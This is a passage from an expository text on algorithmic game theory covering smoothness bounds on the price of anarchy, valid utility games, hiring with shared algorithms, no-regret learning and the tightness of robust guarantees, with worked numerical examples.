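Adrian Vetta introduced a broad class of such games in 2002 under the name of valid utility games. Each player picks a set of items, for example the places where a firm will open shops. Welfare depends only on the combined set of items that the players have picked, through a function V, and the game must meet four conditions:

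- V never falls when the players add an item.
- V has diminishing returns: an extra item adds no more to a large set than it would add to a smaller set inside it.
- Each player's payoff is at least that player's contribution, meaning the amount by which welfare would drop if the player picked nothing.
- The payoffs add up to no more than the welfare.

Competition between shops can meet these conditions. Suppose a customer values a service at 9, the nearest shop can supply it for 3, and the next nearest can supply it for 5. The nearest shop can charge up to 5 before the customer goes elsewhere, so it earns 2 and the customer gains 4, for a total welfare of 6. Without that shop, welfare would have been 9 − 5 = 4, so its profit of 2 equals its contribution to welfare. Diminishing returns hold because a new shop saves customers less when there are already shops nearby.

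Every valid utility game is (1, 1)-smooth, so each pure equilibrium reaches at least 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 of the optimal welfare. To see why, let players move alone from s to their strategies in s*, and write U(s) for the combined set of items in s. Let Z₀ = U(s), and let Zᵢ be the same set after we add the s* items of players 1 to i. Then:

1. Σ Πᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ [V(U(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)) − V(U(∅, s₋ᵢ))]
2. Σ [V(U(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)) − V(U(∅, s₋ᵢ))] ≥ Σ [V(Zᵢ) − V(Zᵢ₋₁)]
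3. Σ [V(Zᵢ) − V(Zᵢ₋₁)] ≥ W(s*) − W(s)

Here ∅ means that player i picks nothing. The first inequality is the condition on contributions, which says that a player who moves alone earns at least what the move adds compared with that player being absent.

The second inequality follows from diminishing returns. On the left, player i's new items are added only to the other players' items in s. On the right, they are added to Zᵢ₋₁, which contains all of those items and usually more, so they add no more value than on the left.

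In the third inequality, successive terms partly cancel, leaving V(Zₖ) − V(Z₀). The set Zₖ contains everything in s and s*, and extra items never lower V, so V(Zₖ) is at least W(s*). The value of Z₀ is W(s).

An example adapted from Roughgarden shows that welfare at an equilibrium can be close to half the optimum. Ten firms can operate in a city whose market is worth 10, split equally among the firms there. One firm can operate only in the city. Each of the other nine can instead serve a town of its own, worth 1. If all ten are in the city, each earns 1. A firm that left for its town would also earn 1, so this is an equilibrium, with a welfare of 10. The optimum puts one firm in the city and nine in the towns, for a welfare of 19. The equilibrium reaches 53 per cent of that. With k firms and a city worth k, the fraction is k/(2k − 1), which approaches one half as k grows.

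The condition on contributions matters most here because a firm that keeps too small a share of the value it creates may not open a shop well worth having, and then the loss has no bound.

### Firms that hire with the same algorithm

A recent application concerns algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same algorithm for advice. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published a model of its effect on hiring. Several firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. All of them would value a given candidate equally, but none knows the candidates' values. Each firm chooses between a ranking from a shared algorithm and a ranking from its own human evaluator, who is less accurate but makes independent mistakes. The firms then act in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Using the algorithm can be every firm's best choice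 whatever the others do, even though the firms would hire better people in total if they all used their evaluators. This is a kind of prisoner's dilemma. A prisoner's dilemma can have any price of anarchy, so the question is how large it can be in this model.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that when firms choose which advice to use in hiring, every equilibrium reaches at least half of the optimal welfare. Welfare is the total expected value of the people hired. The optimum is the most the firms could achieve by coordinating their choice of advice, which is less than they would get if they knew who the best candidates were. The result holds for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private sources, even if firms have access to different ones.

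The proof assumes that the rankings satisfy what Kleinberg and colleagues call stochastic consistency. If we know the positions of all but two candidates, the ranking must be at least as likely to put the better of the two above the other as below it. This holds when the ranking comes from scores that equal each candidate's true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, and for most of the standard statistical models of rankings.

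The game is then (1, 1)-smooth, for a reason similar to the one for shops. At an equilibrium s, other firms hire some of the people from the optimum s* before the firm that would have hired them gets its turn. These people's combined value is at most W(s), so the rest are worth at least W(s*) − W(s). If a firm whose optimal hire is still available switched alone to its optimal source of advice, it would get that person or someone the same ranking puts higher. Stochastic consistency ensures that the higher-ranked person is on average at least as good. The firms' payoffs from switching alone therefore add up to at least W(s*) − W(s).

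No guarantee better than one half is possible under these assumptions. Suppose one candidate is worth 1, another is worth slightly less, and a huge number are worth nothing. One shared source always ranks the best candidate first and the others at random. Another puts the two good candidates at random among the first n places, where n is the number of firms. If all the firms use the second source, they hire both good candidates. If they all use the first, they almost certainly hire only one, but a firm that switched alone would do slightly worse. As the number of firms grows, the total value they hire using the first source approaches half of what they would hire using the second.

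Without stochastic consistency, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. In one example, three firms each hire one of six candidates, who are worth 6, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0. The shared algorithm ranks the candidate worth 3 first and the two worthless candidates next. Each firm's private evaluator ranks the candidate worth 1 first, then the 2, then the 6. If all three firms use their evaluators, they hire people worth 9 in total. If all three use the algorithm, they hire people worth only 3 in total, a third as much, and each firm can expect 1. A firm that switched alone to its evaluator would also get 1, so no firm gains by leaving the algorithm.

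Real rankings may be biased but less perverse than this, so Kleinberg and colleagues also allow the correct order to be as little as 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one. The guaranteed fraction of the optimum is then 1/(1 + 1/(1 − δ)²), which is 45 per cent for δ = 0.1 and 20 per cent for δ = 0.5.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets that fit their model. Their theorem does rule out damage that grows without limit as more firms adopt the same algorithm, but it is less reassuring about any actual market because it allows a loss of up to half the value. It also covers only the total value of the people hired. That total can be high even if every firm rejects the same candidates, which is one of the main objections to monoculture. Other models of monoculture, in which candidates also choose between firms or classifiers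 compete for users, still have no such bound.

### What breaks the condition

Smoothness fails when one more player can raise a resource's cost far out of proportion to its previous level, and the extreme case is a jump from zero. Take the three-player game above, but let each resource be free for a single user and cost each user 1 when it has two or more. If everybody takes the small bundle, every player's cost is 0. If everybody takes the large bundle, each player's cost is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A player who switched alone to the small bundle would share both resources and still have a cost of 2, so this is an equilibrium. Its total cost is 6 and the optimum is 0, so the ratio is infinite. No λ and μ can work, because any λ times an optimal cost of zero is zero.

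Very steep costs have a similar effect. With a continuum of drivers and travel times that are polynomials of degree 4, the worst-case price of anarchy was 2.151. With players who each count as a full unit and costs of x⁴, the best choice of λ ≈ 141 and μ ≈ 0.47 gives a bound of about 268, and some games come arbitrarily close to it. A resource with one user at the optimum may have three at the equilibrium, where a fourth user would face a cost of 4⁴ = 256, compared with 1 for the single user at the optimum. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, and also Awerbuch and colleagues, found that for degree p the worst case grows roughly like p raised to a power proportional to p, whereas with a continuum of drivers it grows only like p/ln p. The difference matters when a few large users share a facility, but not much on a city road, where one more car among thousands changes very little.

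If costs grow faster than any polynomial, the price of anarchy may be unbounded. Suppose a resource with x users costs each of them x! = 1 · 2 · 3 · … · x. There are n + 1 players and n + 1 resources, and player i can use either resource i alone or all the others. If everybody uses their own resource, each pays 1. If everybody uses all the others, each resource has n users and each player pays n · n!. A player who switched to their own resource would be its (n + 1)th user and pay (n + 1)!, which is more, so nobody switches. With six players, everybody pays 600 instead of 1, and the ratio keeps growing as players join.

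The condition can also fail because one player's move cuts everybody off. Suppose three computers are forming a network, and each decides which links to build. In s, A builds links to B and C, and the others build nothing. In s*, B builds links to A and C, and the others build nothing. Either outcome connects everybody at the cost of two links. But if A alone switches to its strategy in s*, which is to build nothing, no links are left. If being disconnected counts as an infinite cost, then no finite λ and μ satisfy the inequality. The equilibria of such games can still be good. Researchers have proved useful bounds for them with arguments that rely more heavily on the equilibrium, using moves that a player would choose in response to what the others are doing.

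## Do the guarantees hold if players never reach equilibrium?

A bound on the price of anarchy covers every equilibrium of a game, but it is of little use if the players never reach one. Players may never reach a pure Nash equilibrium. Some games have none, including some valid utility games and some congestion games whose players differ in size. In other games, one exists but is hard to find. If the players of a congestion game take turns switching to their best strategy, the number of moves they need to reach equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players.

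Every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomise, but they may be unable to find one. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm finds a mixed equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable time. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, infers that people cannot find one in general either, because any procedure a group of people follows is itself an algorithm.

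Even when equilibria are easy to find, players may fail to settle on the same one. Suppose four people each send a job to one of six servers, and each person's cost is the number of jobs on their server. If all four choose different servers, everyone has a cost of 1 and nobody can do better. There are 360 such outcomes, and four strangers choosing at the same time have no way to agree on one.

### From pure to coarse correlated equilibrium

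Roughgarden uses this server game to distinguish four notions of equilibrium, each more permissive than the one before. The strictest is the pure equilibrium, which here puts all four players on different servers. In a mixed equilibrium, each player randomises independently. If everyone picks a server at random, a player meets each of the other three with probability 1/6, so the expected cost is 1 + 3/6 = 3/2. This cost is the same on every server, so nobody gains by choosing differently.

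In a correlated equilibrium, the players' choices can depend on each other. We can imagine a mediator who draws an outcome from a publicly known probability distribution and privately tells each player which strategy to use. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player, having heard their own recommendation, can expect to do better by ignoring it. In the server game, the mediator could pick at random among all the outcomes in which two people share a server and the other two have a server each. A player shares half the time, so the expected cost is again 3/2. If the mediator tells a player to use server 2, the other five servers hold two people if the player is sharing and three if not. That averages 2.5 people spread evenly over five servers, or half a person on each, so moving to another server would also have an expected cost of 3/2 and the player wouldn't gain by it.

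In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the players have less freedom to object. They must decide before they hear the recommendation whether to follow the mediator or to commit to one fixed strategy. Formally, a distribution over outcomes s is a coarse correlated equilibrium if

E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every fixed strategy s′ᵢ,

where E stands for the average over the distribution. Suppose the mediator draws outcomes as before, but only those in which the three occupied servers are 0, 2 and 4, or 1, 3 and 5. The expected cost is still 3/2. A player who committed to server 3 would find it empty half the time. The other half of the time it would have one other person on it on average, so committing also costs 3/2. A player who could wait for the recommendation would do better, however. Anyone told to use server 2 knows that server 3 is empty and could move there for a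 cost of 1. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated one.

Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one, every mixed equilibrium is correlated, and every correlated equilibrium is coarse correlated. A wider class of equilibrium requires less of the players but allows worse outcomes. In the server game, the total cost is 4 in every pure equilibrium and 6 in the examples of the other three kinds.

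### Play without regret

Players can reach coarse correlated equilibria without a mediator, by playing the same game many times and learning from experience. Let s¹, s², …, sᵀ be the outcomes of T rounds. A player's average regret is the difference between what they paid per round and what they would have paid with the best single strategy, if everyone else had acted as they did:

rᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ Cᵢ(sᵗ) − the smallest value, over all fixed strategies s′ᵢ, of (1/T) Σₜ Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, sᵗ₋ᵢ).

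A player has no regret if rᵢ shrinks to zero or below as T grows. The distribution of play in a round picked at random from the T rounds is a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has positive regret. Some learning methods meet a stricter test, in which a player also doesn't wish they had replaced one strategy with another every time they used it. If every player meets that test, play approaches the correlated equilibria.

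Players can have no regret even though they are not at equilibrium in any round. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008) prove this in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* with a game about souvenir sellers. Its smallest version has three sellers, two squares with ten tourists each and a quiet corner with one tourist. The sellers rotate, with one in each place each day, so each sells an average of (10 + 10 + 1)/3 = 7 souvenirs a day. A seller who always stayed on the same square would average about 6.7, selling ten on one day in three and five on the other two, when a competitor would be there too. No seller has any regret, but they are never at equilibrium, because each day the seller in the corner could sell five souvenirs instead of one by moving to a square.

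A player can guarantee low regret without knowing anything about the other players' aims. Rules without randomness, such as repeating whatever has worked best so far, can't guarantee this, because an opponent who can predict each choice can spoil it every time. The standard method, called exponential weights or Hedge, picks strategies at random with probabilities proportional to their weights, and after each round it raises a strategy's weight more the better that strategy would have done. Hartline shows that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and there are d strategies, the expected average regret after T rounds is at most 2√(ln d / T), however the others behave. With ten strategies, this bound is just under 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and just under 0.01 after 100,000.

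### Why the same bound still holds

The three-line proof for smooth games needs an equilibrium only to rule out gains from switching to a fixed strategy, the one each player has in the optimum s*. A coarse correlated equilibrium rules out exactly such gains, so the proof carries over once we take averages. Let the game be (λ, μ)-smooth, and let s be an outcome drawn from a coarse correlated equilibrium:

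1. E[C(s)] = Σ E[Cᵢ(s)], by the definition of social cost
2. Σ E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ Σ E[Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)], **because the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium**
3. Σ E[Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · E[C(s)], because smoothness holds for every outcome

Rearranging gives E[C(s)] ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*), the same bound as for pure equilibria. Roughgarden calls this result an extension theorem. In any coarse correlated equilibrium, the expected cost of an affine congestion game is therefore at most 5/2 times the optimum, and the expected welfare of a valid utility game is at least half the optimum.

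The version for repeated play shows what the players' regret adds to the bound. Let δᵢᵗ = Cᵢ(sᵗ) − Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, sᵗ₋ᵢ) be the amount that player i would have saved in round t by playing their strategy in the optimum. At an equilibrium this is never positive, but in other outcomes it can be. For each round, smoothness gives

C(sᵗ) = Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, sᵗ₋ᵢ) + Σ δᵢᵗ ≤ λ · C(s*) + μ · C(sᵗ) + Σ δᵢᵗ.

Now average over the T rounds. Player i's average saving is at most their average regret rᵢ, because regret compares their play with the best fixed strategy and s*ᵢ is only one of the fixed strategies. Therefore

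average cost per round ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*) + (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ)/(1 − μ).

For affine congestion games, the average cost after any number of rounds is at most 5/2 times the optimum plus 3/2 times the sum of the players' regrets. If nobody has regret in the long run, the regret term disappears and the equilibrium bound remains. The bound does not depend on why regret is low or on which learning method the players use, if any. Only the sum of the regrets has to be small, so one player's regret can be offset by others who do better than their best fixed strategy.

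Blum and colleagues had already proved bounds of this type for several families of games, including valid utility games and congestion games with affine costs. They called the ratio for no-regret players the "price of total anarchy", and in most of their games it equalled the ordinary price of anarchy. The extension theorem explains why the two ratios are equal in games where smoothness gives an exact bound on the price of anarchy.

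For traffic with a continuum of drivers, the theorem adds nothing, because all coarse correlated equilibria of such a game have the same cost. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) proved that when drivers have little regret, the traffic comes close to the equilibrium flow. How fast this happens depends on the drivers' regret and on how steeply travel times rise.

The guarantee covers only the sum of the players' costs. Suppose 100 people each send a job to one of 100 servers in every round, and each person's cost is the number of jobs on their server. In each round, ten people share one server and the other 90 have one each, with the roles rotating so that everyone spends equal time in every position. A person's average cost is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Always using the same server would cost 1.99, because 0.99 others would be there on average, so nobody has any regret. The costs sum to 190 per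 round against an optimum of 100, which is within the bound. But the most crowded server has ten jobs in every round, compared with one at the optimum and about four on average if everyone picked at random, which is an equilibrium. Blum and colleagues proved that with n servers, the ratio of the most crowded server's load to the optimum can grow in proportion to √n for players without regret, compared with log n / log log n at equilibrium.

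### Players who are careless or perverse

Real players may ignore small gains. Suppose we know only that no player can cut their cost by more than a factor of 1 + ε, so that

Cᵢ(s) ≤ (1 + ε) · Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

for every player i and every alternative s′ᵢ. The second line of the proof then picks up a factor of 1 + ε, and the bound becomes

C(s) ≤ (1 + ε)λ / (1 − μ(1 + ε)) · C(s*),

provided that μ(1 + ε) is below 1. With λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, the values for affine congestion games, this is 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε). It equals 5/2 when ε is 0, rises to about 2.9 when players ignore gains of up to 10 per cent, and reaches 5 when ε is 1/2. At ε = 2 the bound breaks down, although Roughgarden notes that other choices of λ and μ give exact bounds for every ε. For traffic with a continuum of drivers, λ = 1 and μ = 1/4 give 4(1 + ε)/(3 − ε), or about 1.52 instead of 1.33 for a tolerance of 10 per cent. The same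 bounds hold for approximate versions of coarse correlated equilibrium.

Some players may not pursue their own interest at all, whether out of malice, error or confusion. In a valid utility game, such players can do only limited harm. Let R be the players with no regret and let everybody else act arbitrarily. Blum and colleagues proved that average welfare is still at least half of what the players in R could achieve at best if they were alone. Write s for what everyone is doing, including the arbitrary players, and s* for the best outcome for R alone. If no player in R gains by switching to their strategy in s*, then

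W(s) ≥ Σ Πᵢ(s) ≥ Σ Πᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ W(s*) − W(s),

where the sums run over R only. The last step works because the arbitrary players can reduce what a player in R would add only by supplying the same value themselves, and W(s) already counts that value. With players who learn over many rounds, the same chain holds on average.

The comparison has to leave out what the players who behave arbitrarily could have contributed, because if they do nothing useful, the others cannot make up for it.

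In the souvenir game, the guarantee also covers each seller individually. With 100 tourists and five sellers, an equal share would be 20 souvenirs a day, and a seller without regret sells at least 12.5 on average, whatever the other four do. If that seller stayed at home, the others would sell 25 each on average, so by setting up next to one of them at random, the seller could expect to sell at least half that. Blum and colleagues show that over many days at least one fixed spot does as well as this on average.

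Congestion games offer no such protection. A player who drives back and forth for no reason slows down everyone else, so the guarantee includes a term for the load such players add. Blum and colleagues note that in some games, players who may do anything can make both welfare and other players' payoffs arbitrarily bad.

### Players who take turns to respond

Learning without regret requires some record of the past. Best-response dynamics is simpler, because one player at a time switches to the lowest-cost strategy given what the others are doing now. In a congestion game this process always ends at a pure equilibrium. The proof uses a whole-number version of the potential Φ from the routing model. A resource with x users contributes the sum of its per-user costs with 1, 2, …, x users, and Φ is the total over all resources. Each move lowers Φ by exactly what the mover saves, and there are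 finitely many outcomes, so the moves must end.

Players may need an exponential number of moves to reach equilibrium, so the cost along the way matters more than the cost of the final equilibrium. Roughgarden proves that if the player with the most to gain always moves next, only a limited number of outcomes along the way cost much more than the equilibrium bound. If an outcome costs more than λ/((1 − μ)(1 − ε)) times the optimum, the amounts that players could each save by switching alone to their strategies in the optimum add up to more than ε(1 − μ) times the present cost. At least one of the k players can save at least 1/k of that total, so the next move reduces Φ by at least a fraction ε(1 − μ)/k. Only a limited number of such reductions can occur before Φ reaches its minimum. With 100 players, affine costs, ε = 0.1 and a starting value of Φ ten times the minimum, at most about 3,450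 outcomes cost more than 2.78 times the optimum.

The total cost can rise even after players reach a good outcome, because a move that helps one player can hurt the others by more. With affine costs, however, later moves can at most double the cost of any outcome along the way. Picking the next player at random works almost as well as picking the one with the most to gain. Some such rule is necessary, because with an unfavourable order of moves it can take exponentially long before any useful guarantee applies.

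The argument also needs the quantity Φ, which many smooth games lack. Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta found valid utility games with k players in which best-response dynamics visits only outcomes worth 1/k of the optimum. Something similar happens in a variant of the earlier game of ten firms, a city and small towns. Here every firm has its own town, worth 1, and the city is worth only 1.1, all of which goes to one firm. Each firm in the city names a whole number, and the remainder when we divide the sum by the number of firms there determines the winner, so a firm can always win the city by changing its number.

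If all ten firms are in the city, each loser's best response is to stay and name the winning number, since 1.1 is more than 1. So no firm leaves, and welfare stays at 1.1. The optimum puts one firm in the city and nine in their towns, for a welfare of 10.1.

If the firms win in turn, each earns 0.11 per round on average, while its own town would have paid 1 every time, so all of them have large regret. Blum and colleagues make the same criticism of best responses in another game where they do badly, and conclude that myopic best response is not always rational. A player who responds only to the present has no guarantee about their own average payoff, since the others may move next. In the game of the ten firms, players without regret would reach at least half of the optimum.

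### How many rounds it takes

The bound for repeated play exceeds the equilibrium guarantee by an amount proportional to the sum of the players' average regrets. If k players each use exponential weights to choose among d actions over T rounds, this excess is at most of order k√(log d / T), so halving this limit takes four times as many rounds. The √T arises because exponential weights protects against worst-case opponents, whereas other learners are more predictable.

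Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, used this to reduce the excess to order k² log d / T. Their methods, known as optimistic learning, give extra weight to recent experience, in the simplest case by counting the latest round twice. Each player's total regret is then at most a constant, plus a multiple of how much that player's payoffs have changed from round to round, minus a multiple of how much the player's own strategy has changed. One player's payoffs change only when other players change their strategies. If the players adjust slowly enough, the strategy terms outweigh the payoff terms when summed over all players, so their combined regret never exceeds a fixed number, however long they play.

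If the strategies never settle down, the negative terms in this cancellation keep accumulating and push the sum of regrets below zero, which improves the bound on welfare. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) proves that in smooth games where every player learns optimistically, either the players come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium or their average welfare is better than the smoothness guarantee.

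A bounded sum does not protect each individual, because other players' negative regrets can offset one player's large regret. Syrgkanis and colleagues could guarantee only that each player's total regret grows no faster than T^(1/4). By 2025 the best bounds grew with log T, as in *Cautious Optimism* (2025). In August, *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) proved for the first time that every player's total regret can stay below a fixed limit in any finite game. That limit grows with the 21st power of the number of players. In September, *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) reduced this to the third power. The same month, *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) reduced it to the square root of the number of players, with a method that uses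 only the latest round to predict the next.

For k players with at most d strategies and payoffs between 0 and 1, Soleymani and Piliouras prove that no player's total regret ever exceeds 96√k (2 + ln d). For 100 players with ten strategies each, that is about 4,130. The ordinary guarantee for exponential weights, 2√(T ln d) after T rounds, is smaller until about 1.85 million rounds have passed. The result settles a long-standing theoretical question, but it makes a practical difference only when there are a great many rounds or few players.

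It also assumes that everyone uses the same method, that the game doesn't change, and that after each round the players learn exactly what each of their strategies would have earned on average against the probabilities the others were using. Abbadi and colleagues point out that with less information, constant regret is impossible except in very special cases. If the other players don't follow the method, a safeguard by Soleymani and Piliouras still keeps a player's total regret to order √T.

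In a large network nobody could observe or even compute such averages. Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, avoid the problem by accepting a slightly worse guarantee. They require only that a learner's cost is close to a small multiple of the cost of the best fixed strategy, a condition that plain exponential weights meets. Players need to know only what their strategies would have cost given what the others actually did. The average cost is then at most

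λ/(1 − μ − ε) · C(s*) + k ln d / (ε(1 − μ − ε)T),

where ε is any positive number below 1 − μ. In an affine congestion game with ten strategies per player, ε = 0.02 raises the factor from 2.5 to 2.58. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the second term is below 0.02 per player after 10,000 rounds, compared with about 0.05 from the ordinary regret bound. A similar result holds when players see only the cost of the strategy they used, although learning then takes longer.

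All these results assume that the same people play the same game throughout. In 2016 Thodoris Lykouris, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos studied a population that changes. In each round, each player leaves with some probability and is replaced by a newcomer who may have different costs and strategies. The optimum then moves over time, so players must do nearly as well as a sequence of strategies that shifts now and then, rather than one fixed strategy. Foster and colleagues show that each shift adds about as much to the second term as learning the game from scratch. The excess therefore settles at a level proportional to how often the players' strategies in the optimum change, instead of vanishing with time. It stays small if those strategies last much longer than it takes to learn them, but a single arrival can change the best strategy for many other players. Foster and colleagues' analysis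 allows faster turnover than the 2016 analysis and covers simpler learning methods, including a noisy version of exponential weights.

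## When is a robust guarantee also the best possible one?

A smoothness bound must hold for every coarse correlated equilibrium, so it can be weaker than a bound for pure equilibria alone. In the game with four people and six servers, every pure equilibrium is optimal, so the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is 1. But one mixed equilibrium has 3/2 times the optimal cost, so no smoothness proof for that game can give a bound below 3/2. Someone confident that the players will settle on a pure equilibrium would want a different kind of proof.

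For whole classes of games, however, a robust guarantee can be as tight as one that covers only pure equilibria. Smoothness gives an upper bound of 5/2 for affine congestion games, and the three-player game with small and large bundles reaches 5/2 at a pure equilibrium, so no proof could give a smaller upper bound for that class.

### Tight classes

Roughgarden calls a class of games tight if

the highest price of anarchy for pure equilibria in any game of the class = the lowest λ/(1 − μ) for which every game of the class is (λ, μ)-smooth.

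If a maximum or minimum is not attained, the supremum or infimum replaces it. The left-hand side is taken only over games that have a pure equilibrium. It cannot exceed the right-hand side, because a smoothness proof for the class bounds the ratio in every game in the class.

Tightness is similar to strong duality in optimisation theory. Suppose a factory wants the most profitable production plan for a limited stock of materials. The companion problem is to find prices at which the materials in each product are worth at least the profit on that product. At any such prices, the value of the whole stock is an upper bound on the factory's profit, and by strong duality, the lowest of these bounds equals the highest profit. In a tight class, games correspond to production plans and pairs (λ, μ) to prices. Every pair gives an upper bound on the ratio, and some game reaches the lowest bound or comes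 arbitrarily close to it.

In a tight class, the worst-case ratio is therefore the same for pure, mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. If someone proves, by any method, that pure equilibria throughout the class cost at most ρ times the optimum, the same bound holds for players who merely have no regret. Roughgarden calls such bounds "intrinsically robust". The ratios can still differ within a single game in the class. The server game is an affine congestion game, and its ratio is 1 for pure equilibria but at least 3/2 when mixed equilibria are included.

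### Why congestion games are tight

Roughgarden proved that congestion games are tight for every set of allowed cost functions, provided that costs are never negative and never fall as users join. The proof turns the search for the best λ and μ into a problem in plane geometry, and the solution can be used to construct a worst-case game.

Suppose that a resource with cost function c has x users in the outcome s and y users in the outcome s*. A congestion game is smooth if every such resource satisfies

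c(x + 1) · y ≤ λ · c(y) · y + μ · c(x) · x.

Once we fix c, x and y, the only unknowns are λ and μ, so the inequality admits all points on one side of a straight line in the (λ, μ) plane. A pair (λ, μ) works if it lies on the right side of every line. For the cost function c(x) = x with at most two users, only three of the lines matter:

| Users in s | Users in s* | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | λ ≥ 1 |
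| 1 | 1 | λ + μ ≥ 2 |
| 2 | 1 | λ + 4μ ≥ 3 |

The bound λ/(1 − μ) improves as μ decreases along the line λ + μ = 2 and as μ increases along the line λ + 4μ = 3. The best point is where the lines cross, at λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, which gives 5/2. The point (λ, μ) = (2.2, 0.2) on the second line gives 2.75, and (1.5, 0.5) on the first gives 3.

The two lines that cross determine how many users each resource needs in a worst-case game. Some resources should have one user at both the equilibrium and the optimum, and others should have two at the equilibrium and one at the optimum. With only the first kind, nobody switches because a player's cost would rise from 1 to 2, but the equilibrium is no worse than the optimum. With only the second kind, a player using two resources at a cost of 2 each could switch to a single resource at a cost of 3, so the bad outcome would not be an equilibrium. With equal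 numbers of both kinds, each player has a cost of 5 and would still have a cost of 5 after switching, so the bad outcome is an equilibrium.

Roughgarden arranges the resources of each kind in a ring so that they all have the same number of users. Each player uses a run of neighbouring resources, starting one place after the previous player's run. Here this gives the three-player game that Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found.

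The method also works where the answer is harder to guess. If costs are multiples of x², the two lines that cross are λ + 8μ = 9, from resources with two users at the equilibrium and one at the optimum, and λ + 27μ = 16, from resources with three users at the equilibrium and one at the optimum. They meet at λ = 115/19 and μ = 7/19, so the bound is 115/12, or about 9.58. A game that reaches this bound has four players and two rings of four resources, with a cost per user of 11x² on the first ring and x² on the second. In the bad equilibrium, each player uses two neighbouring resources on the first ring and three on the second. Resources on the first ring then have two users each, and those on the second have three, so a player's cost is 2 × 44 + 3 × 9 = 115. A player who switched to one resource on each ring, the one just before those they use now, would face 11 × 9 + 16 = 115. If all four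 players switch this way, each has a cost of 11 + 1 = 12.

The ratio must equal λ/(1 − μ) because every step of the three-line proof is an equality. The equilibrium step is an equality because players are indifferent between their two strategies, and the smoothness step is one because every resource lies exactly on one of the two lines. Roughgarden extends the result to infinite sets of cost functions by taking limits. For some very steep functions, such as x!, there is no best point (λ, μ), so he uses the game in which each player chooses between one resource and all the others.

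For a finite list of cost functions and at most n users per resource, finding the worst ratio means comparing about n² lines per function. The worst-case games can also be drawn as ring-shaped road networks with roads in both directions. These rings are enough to produce the worst case when each player has a noticeable effect on costs, just as two parallel roads are enough for a continuum of drivers. A similar theorem covers players of different sizes, but according to *The Impact of Selfish Behavior in Load Balancing Games* (2022), it requires that rescaling the load in any allowed cost function gives another allowed function.

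### Classes that are not tight

Restricting the players' choices can make the best smoothness bound no longer tight. When every player chooses one link from the same list of parallel links with affine costs, the worst ratio for pure equilibria is 4/3, and two drivers on Pigou's roads are enough to reach it. But this class also includes the scheduling game with m people and m machines. The cost of its mixed equilibrium is 2 − 1/m times the optimum, which approaches 2 as m grows, so no smoothness proof for parallel links can give a bound below 2.

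The proofs of 4/3 use more facts about pure equilibria than a smoothness proof is allowed to use. One of them, for example, relies on the fact that pure equilibria in these games minimise the potential Φ. So we can rely on the 4/3 bound only if we have reason to think the players will reach a pure equilibrium. This is consistent with the theorem about congestion games, because the worst cases in that theorem need players who choose bundles of resources, and different players need different bundles. Roughgarden left open whether "sufficiently rich" strategy sets are enough to make a class tight.

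The gap can be much larger in network formation games, which are not smooth for any finite λ and μ if being disconnected has infinite cost. We can see how the gap grows by making that cost finite. Suppose two computers, A and B, want a connection. Either can build the link at a cost of 1 to itself, and without a link each has a cost of M > 1. In a pure equilibrium, exactly one of them builds, for an optimal total cost of 1. In a mixed equilibrium, each builds with probability 1 − 1/M and has an expected cost of 1, so the expected total is 2.

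Smoothness gives a far worse bound. Let s be the outcome in which A builds and s* the one in which B builds. Starting from s, A's cost would be M if it alone switched to its strategy in s*, and B's would be 1 if it alone switched. Both outcomes have a total cost of 1, so λ + μ must be at least M + 1. The best choice is λ = M + 1 and μ = 0, which gives a bound of M + 1, or 1,001 when M is 1,000.

The direct proof that pure equilibria are optimal here uses moves that depend on what the other computer is doing. Roughgarden says this is the most common reason that the proof of a bound is not a smoothness proof. He adds that in most such cases mixed equilibria are known to be strictly worse than pure ones, so no proof could extend the bound to them without loss.

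### How far the bound reaches

The example also shows that a smoothness bound can be much too high even for coarse correlated equilibria. Either computer can guarantee itself a cost of 1 by always building, so no coarse correlated equilibrium costs more than 2. Nadav and Roughgarden, in *The Limits of Smoothness*, determined which outcomes account for the rest. The best smoothness bound for a game is exactly the worst ratio among all probability distributions over outcomes that satisfy

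E[C(s)] ≤ Σ E[Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)].

This condition requires that the players have no regret on average over the group, when each player's only alternative is their strategy in the optimum. The extension theorem uses only this condition. Nadav and Roughgarden added the converse, that a smoothness bound can never be lower than the inefficiency of the worst distribution that meets the condition. They proved this by duality, since the search for the worst distribution and the search for the best λ and μ are duals of each other.

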